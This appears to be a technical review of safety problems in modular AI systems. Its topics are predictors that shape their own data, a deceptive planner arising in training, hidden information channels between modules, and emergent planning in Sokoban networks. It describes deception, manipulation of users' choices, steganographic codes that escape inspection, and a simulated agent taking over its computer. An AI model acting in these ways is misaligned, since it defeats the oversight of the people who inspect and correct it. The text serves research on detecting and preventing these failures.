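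$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The first part improves the model's guesses on the data as they are. The second measures how the loss changes because the model changes the data. Ordinary training on collected data follows only the first part, and that was enough to make the stock forecast self-fulfilling. Training that also followed the second part would directly reward the system for influencing the data.

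Byrnes suggests three ways to avoid the problem. People can avoid using the model while it learns, then permanently turn off learning and study what it has learned. They can use its predictions but keep the consequences out of its future training data. Or they can give it a record of their actions, so that it learns, for example, that a stock's price rose because people bought the stock. In a modular agent, the third normally happens by default, because the world model has access to the planner's actions.

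But giving the world model the action as an input creates a different problem if the agent also uses its forecasts to choose the action. LeCun's actor carries out only the best of the plans it compares, so the forecasts for the others are never checked against a real outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this problem with an example from earlier work. A person wants a particular outcome, which has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens.

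If the predictor reports its actual estimates, the person takes the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If it reports that the first action has a 20% chance of success, the person takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The score rises because the second action's result is easier to predict and nobody tests the false prediction about the first.

A gradient on the chosen action's forecast doesn't train the predictor to give this false forecast, because that forecast never enters the loss. Hudson lists four other ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes. The model might itself search for predictions that will score well. Selection between models, by engineers or by the market, might favour those that influence their data. A model trained on historical data might generalize to influencing outcomes once its predictions can affect them. Or developers might build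 powerful models by a method other than gradient-based updates.

### Search inside the module and effects outside it

Byrnes expects world models to contain search. A network might try several strategies for interpreting a blurry image, estimate which is most likely to succeed, and use that one. This would make the network a mesa-optimizer in the technical sense, and training would reward the search because better strategies produce better guesses. If the network judges strategies by a poor standard, it makes bad guesses until training corrects it. Byrnes calls this a capability problem rather than a safety problem.

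He calls this kind of search "within-universe" processing. Its intended effects all lie inside the algorithm, and they would be the same if the computer ran in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. He calls computation that a system performs because of its expected effects on the outside world "4th-wall-breaking" processing, after the theatre term for addressing the audience. A real robot that repeats a movement because the movement earned reward is already doing this second kind of processing.

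A module can have information about itself and still be safe. Byrnes imagines a network that has to predict what its own internal activity was a moment earlier. The network could treat this activity as another prediction target, without changing it to make the next prediction easier.

His central claim is that training on fixed data rewards the internal search but not the computation aimed outside. If a network starts to take slight account of its outside effects, its guesses about words or images that already exist don't improve, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. In the comments, he called it a "low-confidence hunch" that training would therefore produce only within-universe processing, but he was much more confident that a model limited to such processing would be safe.

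Byrnes also raised two difficulties. First, a mind built entirely from experience inside a world can start trying to influence things outside it. Some people, for example, believe our universe is a simulation and may try to influence whoever runs it. Second, a world model that simulates such a person in detail might carry out that person's plan for taking over the computer. He hopes to address this by limiting how much the world model computes at a time and using a planner that learns to avoid dangerous simulations.

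### Would a deceptive planner arise anyway?

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that training could produce a dangerous planner without rewarding it for its effects on the outside world. A deceptive model has some goal of its own and predicts well during training because doing so serves that goal later. The commenter expected such models mainly because they are simple. Many networks fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent tends to find the simpler ones, so training may produce a deceptive planner if that is the simplest network that predicts well.

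Byrnes answered that this argument works better for a robot trained by reinforcement learning. A robot that can't plan in the real world does badly at its task, so every good candidate contains a planner, and only the planner's goal is undetermined. A module that predicts fixed data can do its job without planning real-world actions. Leaving out that ability should make the module simpler without making it less accurate, so simplicity would count against the deceptive planner.

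Byrnes then acknowledged the weak point of his reply, which is that planning may add little complexity to a system that already has the other abilities good guessing requires, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. The commenter agreed that this was basically his objection. Byrnes thought the objection was wrong but wasn't very certain, and neither offered a measurement of how much complexity planning adds.

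The answer probably depends on what the module has to predict. Byrnes's reply is most convincing for a network that estimates object positions from single images, because nothing in that task resembles choosing a course of action. It is less convincing for a model that predicts human writing, if Hubinger and colleagues are right that predicting people requires mechanisms for long-term planning. Measuring planning inside trained networks could establish whether those mechanisms are present, but not what goal they would serve.

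Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless think that deception is less likely in predictors than in most other systems. A deceptive model has a simplicity advantage when the intended goal is complicated, such as satisfying human preferences. But to represent the goal of predicting its data, a model that already understands the world needs to add only a short description of how the data come about, for example which websites somebody copied and when. A deceptive model wouldn't need this description built in, but it would need some specification of its own goal, and Hubinger and colleagues couldn't say which would be simpler.

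*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer argument for safe predictors that tries to replace such intuitions with a theorem. It proposes a system that estimates the probability of statements from a fixed dataset. Training never uses the effects of a released prediction as a signal, a property called consequence-invariance. The dataset also records most text as a claim that somebody made, so the predictor treats a sentence expressing a wish as evidence about its author instead of imitating it. Separate code that people can audit does any planning the whole system needs.

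Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. One assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce. They argue that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that without a signal from consequences, training would find that pattern only by accident.

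This makes Byrnes's hunch more precise but doesn't fully answer the commenter. A single compact goal could produce many coordinated errors, so coordination alone doesn't show that a pattern is rare. The proof is also about a design for which Bengio and colleagues give requirements. They state what the data-labeling step must do but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

### A causal path from the report to the score

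It is easier to determine whether a module could gain by influencing something than whether it will learn to do so. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for the first question, based on a causal diagram. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The variable $D$ is the decision and $U$ is the score.

They say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ when the decision's effect on $X$ matters for the score. Formally, for every optimal way of deciding $\pi^*$,

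$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the decision-maker observes. $U_{X_d}$ is what the score would be if $X$ took the value that some decision $d$ would give it, while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from $D$ through $X$ to $U$.

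Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and gets a point for every click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may get more points by changing the opinions. They remove this incentive by scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't raise the score.

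A perception module's decision is what to report. If engineers score its reports on logged images, those images exist before the module reports anything. The report affects the score directly but can't affect the images, so the module can't have a control incentive on what it sees.

If the module runs on a moving robot and learns from the images the robot collects, its report affects the planner's route, which affects the next images and, through them, the module's errors. This holds even with a stop-gradient on the interface.

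Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can take a dim corridor where perception misreads 10% of images or a bright one where it misreads 2%. Each route produces 50 images. If perception always reports its best estimate, the robot takes the shorter, dim corridor, and perception makes 5 errors on average. If perception falsely reports an obstacle at the entrance to the dim corridor, the robot takes the bright one, and perception makes 2 errors on average, counting the false report. The false report therefore reduces the module's total errors, even though the labels are correct and nobody scores the module on navigation.

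If engineers install the same lights in both corridors, the path in the diagram remains, but a false report no longer brings any benefit. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't measure the strength of an incentive and that engineers must know the causes to draw the diagram. The test also describes the best possible decision, not what training produces. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intention. An incentive depends on whether control over a variable would help or harm optimal behaviour, while intention depends on why an agent actually chose its behaviour.

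The corridor example shows why training may never find a false report that would reduce the module's later errors. If each update uses only the error on the current image, the false report counts as a mistake and the later reduction in error doesn't count. The incentive still exists, but engineers can remove it by recording the training images on routes that the module's reports didn't influence.

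Training on logged images still doesn't determine how the module behaves after deployment. Hubinger and colleagues point out that when a model is trained only on the past, its training data include no cases where its prediction changed the answer, or where its prediction should have changed the answer but didn't. The data therefore train it neither to exploit its influence nor to ignore it.

### Experiments on changing the data

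In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learning systems start to exploit their influence on their own data. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the training method would teach the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. A system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

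In the simplest test, a system predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Zero is the best prediction for both if the system ignores how its predictions affect later numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. The system can therefore give up some accuracy now for more accuracy later.

A second test uses a game in which a player plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by one point. Constant cooperation averages 0 points per round and constant defection averages −0.5. The learning algorithm optimizes only the current round's score, so it should defect.

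Ordinary gradient-based training almost never exploited the influence in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance to improve their future data, even though the loss and reward were unchanged. This fits Byrnes's distinction between backpropagation and trial and error, since population-based training selects learners by their recorded scores, regardless of what produced those scores.

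Leaving out the population didn't always prevent the problem. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in 3 of 5 runs, although it too was supposed to consider only the current round. The player usually repeated its last move, so cooperation was correlated with the good results of having cooperated before, and Q-learning treated those results as effects of the current move.

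Only one or two adjustable numbers determined how these learners behaved, so they couldn't have planned. The tests show that selection can favour learners that influence the data even if they can't plan. Selection would probably favour planning as well only if influencing the data took several steps that a fixed habit couldn't produce.

The results still point to a risk in a common engineering practice. A team might train twenty perception modules on labelled images, run each on a robot, and keep the one with the fewest errors on the images its own robot collected. In the corridor example, this comparison favours modules that steer the robot towards the light, even though every gradient came from true labels. Testing all twenty on the same images would avoid this.

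Krueger and colleagues tried a related fix called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's influence benefits the next. In the two simple tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article makes users more interested in its topic and can attract or drive away different types of user. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive. Recommendations influence users by design in this simulation, so it can't show how common the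 problem is in real services.

In real services, the data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that predicts which patients need care first. The system may affect when patients arrive, while the population ages regardless. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) provides a mathematical framework for data that change in both ways and analyses when repeated retraining can keep up. Drift in the data is therefore not enough evidence that a module is shaping its own data. Engineers who suspect this need a comparison in which the module's outputs have no effect.

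When a predictor's forecasts decide which action a person takes, it can score better by steering them towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict. Hudson tested a remedy that uses at least two predictors and scores each by how much better it does than the others. Steering then gives a predictor no advantage, because the others benefit too. In a toy environment, models trained this way didn't learn to manipulate even when the environment rewarded it. In models that had already learned to manipulate, this training stopped the manipulation faster and more completely than removing the incentive did. This suggests that a module that has learned to shape its data may keep doing so for some time after engineers switch it to a fixed dataset.

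## Information that crosses an interface unintended

If a perception module has learned to plan, the result normally has to cross the interface inside the ordinary description of the scene, because the module has no other output. The format of that description limits how much information can cross. Ten yes-or-no answers can carry 10 bits, enough for 1,024 different messages, while ten 16-bit numbers can carry up to 160 bits. A network rarely controls its outputs precisely enough to use all of that capacity, but the result of planning can be very small, since a choice among a thousand routes takes only about 10 bits.

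A true description often needs far fewer bits than its format provides. One widely used dataset labels photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a bird has a red wing. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that all training photographs of a species have the same attributes. True descriptions therefore follow at most 200 patterns, which 8 bits are enough to tell apart, leaving the other 104 bits of the format with no assigned use.

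### Networks that must name concepts first

Most experiments on leakage use a two-module system called a concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) studied systematically. An encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into concepts that people have named, and a final module $f$ computes the answer from those concepts alone. For a knee x-ray, one concept might be the presence of bone spurs, and the answer is the severity of the arthritis. A doctor can read the concepts and correct a wrong one.

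Koh and colleagues compared joint training with two kinds of separate training. Joint training minimizes $\lambda L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{task}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count. In independent training, the final module learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of an encoder that has already finished training. All three methods had about the same task error as ordinary networks.

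Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether jointly trained models rely on their concepts. They used 36,369 knee x-rays, each labelled with a severity grade and ten clinical concepts, and limited each model to one concept. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gives a root-mean-square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 with one concept, and using all ten lowered the error only to 0.42.

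A single concept can do this only if the encoder's output for that concept closely tracks the grade. The encoder had therefore learned to do the grading meant for the next module. This is good evidence of a misplaced skill, but the skill is simple, because grading an image doesn't involve comparing courses of action.

Sequential training gave errors between 0.56 and 0.76, which Margeloiu and colleagues considered similar to the errors with the true concepts. But the errors from sequential training were lower in nine of the ten cases, which suggests that some extra information still got through.

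Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how information can cross an interface unintended. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained an encoder to report whether each remaining digit was a four and whether it was a five. The correct answer to both questions was always no. A second network then had to tell even digits from odd ones using only these two reports. It should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

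The encoder outputs probabilities, so a digit that looks slightly more like a four gets a slightly higher probability of being a four. These small differences preserve some of the image's overall shape, which the second network learned to use. The leak was a by-product of outputting degrees of confidence rather than a misplaced skill, since the encoder received no training signal from the even-or-odd task.

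Joint training adds pressure to send information that the list of concepts leaves out. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the task was to decide whether at least two of three random numbers were positive, but the concept labels covered only two of them. Two signs determine the answer half the time, and otherwise the model has to guess, so the best possible accuracy from those signs alone is 75%. The joint models exceeded 90% whenever $\lambda$ was 0.1 or less. Adding a third, unlabelled output for the missing sign didn't solve the problem, because that output didn't consistently capture the sign and the labelled outputs still contained information about one another.

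### Measuring a leak

A leak may not show up in any ordinary accuracy score. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two jointly trained models that both reported every concept correctly and answered every question correctly. When they replaced the reported concepts with the true ones, one model still answered perfectly, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. The second model's reports were correct once rounded to yes or no, but its final module had been reading the answer from the unrounded values.

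Parisini and colleagues measure such leaks with mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which is how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. If $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat c_i$ the reported one, $y$ the correct answer and $H(y)$ the total uncertainty about it, their main score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

A second score measures how much more information two reported concepts carry about each other than the true concepts do. Across eight datasets, the main score's correlation with the loss in performance when true concepts were inserted ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

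They then used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage was higher when the concept labels had little weight in training and when the format could carry more information than the concepts required. Removing concepts that the task needed raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a final module too simple for its task raised it in 7 of 9, which fits the two-door example, where the planner was weak.

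Missing concepts matter in practice because nobody can list everything relevant. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The decision also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts, so the model may encode signs of spread in its report of the tumour's grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change the information about spread too.

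Both scores measure outputs one at a time or in pairs, so they would miss an answer encoded in whether two otherwise uninformative outputs agree. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested a different measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the type of classifier that reads the concepts.

A design can also get a low leakage score for a bad reason. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' scores to four designs, with one training run each. A design that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts had by far the lowest score, 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. Its answer didn't depend on the concepts, so no extra information needed to leak into them.

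Researchers also disagree about which measure of leakage to trust. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that new training penalties reduced leakage on three datasets, as measured by two older scores. Parisini and colleagues found that one of those scores stays high even for models built so that they can't leak, and that the other tends to move in the wrong direction. The penalties may well work, but these scores are weak evidence that they do.

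### The price of closing the channel

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training requires each output to contain its concept but does not require it to exclude other information. To add that requirement, they use a small function that predicts each output from the true concept alone, and they penalize the squared distance between the prediction and the actual output. This pushes two images with the same concept value towards the same output. Adding random noise to the outputs also makes fine differences harder to use.

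To measure the effect, they left some relevant facts off the concept list. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about those facts the outputs resolved, beyond what the true concepts reveal.

| Images | Hidden information, ordinary training | Hidden information, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
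| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the concepts contain almost no information about the answer, so nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy came from the leak. Almudévar and colleagues say the lower accuracy shouldn't count against their method, since the ordinary model had relied on information it wasn't supposed to send. That is fair for these two datasets, but on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images, the penalty lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any of the leak.

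A small measured leak can also carry enough information for the task. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, hidden information fell to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. The measure tracked particular missing facts, and the final module still received the information required for the task.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that leaks nothing will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on bird photographs using only 22 attributes as concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers in its interface identified 73.3%, and its concept reports were about as accurate.

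The second model was trained with an extra loss for the task error that remains after true concepts replace all the reported ones. This kept the labelled outputs meaningful, so corrections still improved the answer. For a typical species, the two models shared about 4.3 of the five most important inputs to the final module. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting points shared about 4.5.

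This helps a user who wants to correct a concept, but it is less useful to a designer who wants to know which module does what, because the 500 unlabelled numbers could contain most of the answer without these tests detecting it.

Users rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can do harm even when the leak meets Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions. For example, suppose a car must choose the larger of two gaps in traffic, 10 metres on the left and 9 on the right. The perception module overstates both by 2 metres, so the planner compares 12 with 11 and still chooses the left. If a user corrects only the left figure, the planner compares 10 with 11 and chooses the gap on the right, which is smaller.

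Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that the harm from a correction can be arbitrarily large even when those conditions hold almost exactly. In their experiments, training on fully corrected concepts reduced the harm from full correction but didn't reliably prevent harm from partial correction. They added a penalty for any step toward full correction that makes the answer worse. Training with both losses made harmful corrections rarer and milder without reducing accuracy.

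### Hidden photographs and misnamed modules

Before researchers studied concept bottlenecks, they had seen networks develop private codes. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu et al., 2017) examined two networks trained together, one to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the other to turn the maps back into photographs. Part of the training score measured how closely the final photograph matched the original.

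A street map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, yet the photographs reconstructed from the generated maps had these details right. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the maps, they saw a faint, finely varying pattern. The first network had learned to encode the missing details in this pattern, and the second had learned to use them. They saw the same behaviour on other kinds of images. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that an attacker could exploit such a hidden channel by altering the pattern without visibly changing the map.

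The code developed without being designed because the score rewarded exact reconstruction and the map could hold extra information. The first network was storing information, not doing the second network's job, but a perception network could send a route in the same way if it had learned to find one.

Neural module networks are a closer example of misplaced skills. They answer a question by chaining small networks with names such as "find" and "count", and the chain is supposed to show how the system reached its answer. Subramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, compared the modules' outputs with human annotations of what each module should have produced. They found that straightforward training did not make the modules do the jobs they were named for. Several changes to the training and design made the modules much more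 faithful to those jobs, with little loss of performance. As in the concept experiments, correct final answers did not show that the parts were doing their assigned work.

### What a driving planner reads

In self-driving research, developers often use the planner's error to train perception. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) describes a single trainable system that connects tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning. Its modules exchange learned vectors, which are long lists of numbers without assigned meanings. Separate output layers turn these vectors into the boxes and lane lines that engineers see. An engineer may therefore see an accurate picture of the road while the planner uses information in the vectors that the picture doesn't show.

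The gain from joint training can be modest, as it was in the ForeDrive driving system. It plausibly arises because perception labels cover a fixed list of things, such as cars and lanes, while training on planning error can also lead the encoder to keep unlisted details, such as a puddle. If so, the encoder is sending extra facts about the scene and not a plan.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied planners on a popular set of recorded drives and found that those given the car's own speed relied mostly on it and made little use of perception. Many of the recorded drives are simple, and a car that is going straight usually continues straight, so the result reflects the benchmark as much as the planners. A good score on such a benchmark therefore can't show that the planner is using the scene reported by perception.

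In other designs, the planner doesn't receive the report. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which mapping, forecasting and planning run side by side from one shared encoding. Engineers can switch off mapping and forecasting during driving to save time, because the planner doesn't take their output. Training those parts still shapes the encoding the planner uses.

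Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a middle course in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The components of its driving system exchange learned vectors and train end to end, so the planner doesn't have to depend only on a readable account of the scene. The system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, which help the company check its behaviour.

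### Swapping a module

Engineers can look for a private code by replacing a module with another built to the same specification. They train a second perception module, B, on the labels alone, without contact with the planner that trained alongside the original module, A. If B's reports are about as accurate as A's but the robot does much worse with B, the planner was probably using something in A's output that the specification doesn't mention.

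The engineers first have to work out how much of the drop comes from ordinary differences in accuracy. One way is to train a reference planner $g_0$ on true descriptions, so that it can't have learned A's code. If $S(P, g)$ is the robot's score with perception module $P$ and planner $g$, and $g_A$ is the planner that trained with A, then the unexplained drop is

$$\Delta = \big[S(A, g_A) - S(B, g_A)\big] - \big[S(A, g_0) - S(B, g_0)\big]$$

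Suppose the original planner completes 92% of routes with A and 80% with B, while the reference planner completes 88% with A and 86% with B. The ordinary difference in accuracy between A and B accounts for about 2 of the 12 points the original planner loses, which leaves 10 unexplained. Repeating the comparison with several versions of B would show how much of this is chance.

A large $\Delta$ can arise even if A was not planning. For example, A may overstate every distance by half a metre, and the original planner may have learned to allow for this. Briefly training that planner with B would correct such a mismatch. If the score stays low after this training, A's reports probably contained something useful that B's lack. Losses mainly on routes with long detours would suggest planning, while losses mainly on wet roads would suggest that A's reports included facts about the scene that the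 specification left out.

The test can also miss a leak. B would probably have a by-product leak much like A's if both modules report probabilities and learned from the same labels, as in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment. Other modules may also be able to read A's messages. Gou and colleagues' captioner, for example, wrote its solutions in English, which any reasoner can read. If A did the same, the reference planner would benefit from A's messages too, and subtracting its loss would hide part of the effect.

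Inserting true concepts, as Parisini and colleagues did, amounts to swapping in a perfect replacement. This needs no second network, but it works only when the true values are known. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) applied the same check to groups of agents that choose actions through a concept bottleneck, taking the true values from the simulator. Real roads don't supply these values, so developers of driving systems would need independently trained modules or careful hand labelling.

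### Rounding, labels and stop-gradients

Rounding each output to yes or no removes the information carried by its degree of confidence. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used tasks in which the true concepts give no information about the answer. Models that passed on probabilities were still highly accurate, but rounding the probabilities reduced their accuracy to about 50%, which is chance.

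Yes-or-no answers can still reveal more than designers expect. Mahinpei and colleagues divided digit images by random rules with no human meaning and gave a network the true answers for each image. With 100 such rules, the network correctly classified digits as even or odd 78% of the time, compared with 92% when it received an encoder's probabilities for the same rules. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) counts this as leakage through irrelevant concepts, whereas Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained yes-or-no models as free of leakage by definition. If leakage means information beyond an answer's intended meaning, a true answer doesn't leak, even if it helps a network with another task.

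False answers can carry unintended information to the next module, and joint training can encourage this because engineers can estimate a gradient through the step that rounds outputs to yes or no. If each of 112 yes-or-no outputs is wrong 1% of the time, the pattern of errors can carry up to $112 \times h(0.01) \approx 9$ bits, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8 bits. The actual amount would be lower because the next module can't always tell a false answer from a true one, but 99% accuracy doesn't rule out a useful message. A planner with memory could also collect a longer message over many consecutive reports.

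Local supervision, in which perception has its own labels, discourages large distortions but leaves room for small ones, as in the two-door example. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as they gave the concept labels more weight but levelled off above zero. When this weight, $\lambda$, went above roughly 10, the models often learned the task badly or began to leak more again. Labels also don't directly limit unlabelled outputs, such as Espinosa Zarlenga's 500 additional numbers.

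A stop-gradient prevents the planner's error from influencing what perception learns to send. By-products still cross the interface, and the planner can learn to use them, as the second network did with the digits. If perception's own training target has led it to predict what people will do, those predictions can cross as well. Rounding the outputs would remove much of this information, but the planner could then no longer distinguish a pedestrian who is certainly there from one who is only probably there.

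## Networks that learn to plan without a planning module

Gou and colleagues' captioner already had the skill that its reward brought out, so it leaves open whether ordinary training can produce planning from scratch. The best evidence on that question comes from game-playing networks and language models whose designers gave them no search procedure. Because none of these networks had a separate planner, this evidence can show that a network learns to plan, but not that planning moves from one module to another.

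### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Researchers use the game to study planning because the effect of a bad push often appears only many moves later. Their standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid.

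In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban using model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The version that most later studies examine has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It keeps the numbers for the next move, so it has a memory laid out like the board.

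The DRC rivalled systems with explicit planners, and it solved more levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait before its first move. They concluded that it was planning. But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so other researchers examined the network's internal activity.

### Reading the planned moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its moves because of them.

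Researchers trained a DRC on 250 million moves and looked inside the network for two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The board alone does not determine these facts, because they depend on what the network does later.

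To find them, Bush and colleagues used linear probes. If $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square, the probe computes a score for each value $k$,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the value with the highest score. Training the probe adjusts only the weights $w_k$ and leaves the network unchanged.

A probe that is too powerful might solve the puzzle itself instead of reading the network's solution. This probe has only 160 weights, and similar probes did far worse when given the board instead of the network's activity. Adding the activity of neighbouring squares barely improved the probe, so the network stores each square's part of the plan at that square.

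Bush and colleagues drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. From one tick to the next, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that saves work by searching from both ends until the paths meet. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. In others, the path from a box switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues took these revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans, though this part of their evidence consists of individual examples.

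They also measured the effect of extra computing time by keeping the player still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 more ticks. Over those ticks, the probes' readings predicted what the player later did with steadily greater accuracy. In the first 50 million moves of training, plans that the probes could read developed at about the same time as the network's ability to solve more levels after a wait.

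### Changing the plan

Researchers use causal interventions to test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. They change the activity that the probe reads and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for value $k$ to a square's activity, replacing $g$ with $g + w_k$, which raises the probe's score for that value.

They designed levels with a short route and a longer one, either for the player to walk or for a box to travel. The network normally took the short route. They added the weights for "never" on the short route, and added the weights for the direction leading along the longer route at its start. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the longer route.

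| Layer changed | Longer walk, probe weights | Longer walk, random weights | Longer push, probe weights | Longer push, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights gave widely varying results, but the probes' weights did much better on average in every layer. The intervention also changed the arrows on other squares, which suggests that the network formed a new plan around the change and wasn't just reacting at one square.

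These levels were simple and handmade. Working at the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested their own DRC on hard standard levels (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They also intervened more precisely, making the smallest change in activity that raised the probe's score to a chosen level.

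Changing the planned direction of a box altered the next action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when all three alternative directions were tried and a case counted as a success if any of them worked. For the player's own direction, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. The planned route of the boxes seems to drive behaviour on hard levels, and the player's route mostly follows from it.

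Many of the failures involved pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the interventions failed simply because they changed the activity at only one square, while the activity at other squares still represented the old plan. Another possibility is that the network evaluated the pushes and rejected them.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, while placing a box earns 1 and finishing the level earns 10. If we ignore the discount that training applies to later rewards, a six-move circle makes up for its 0.6 penalty when it raises the chance of finishing by six percentage points.

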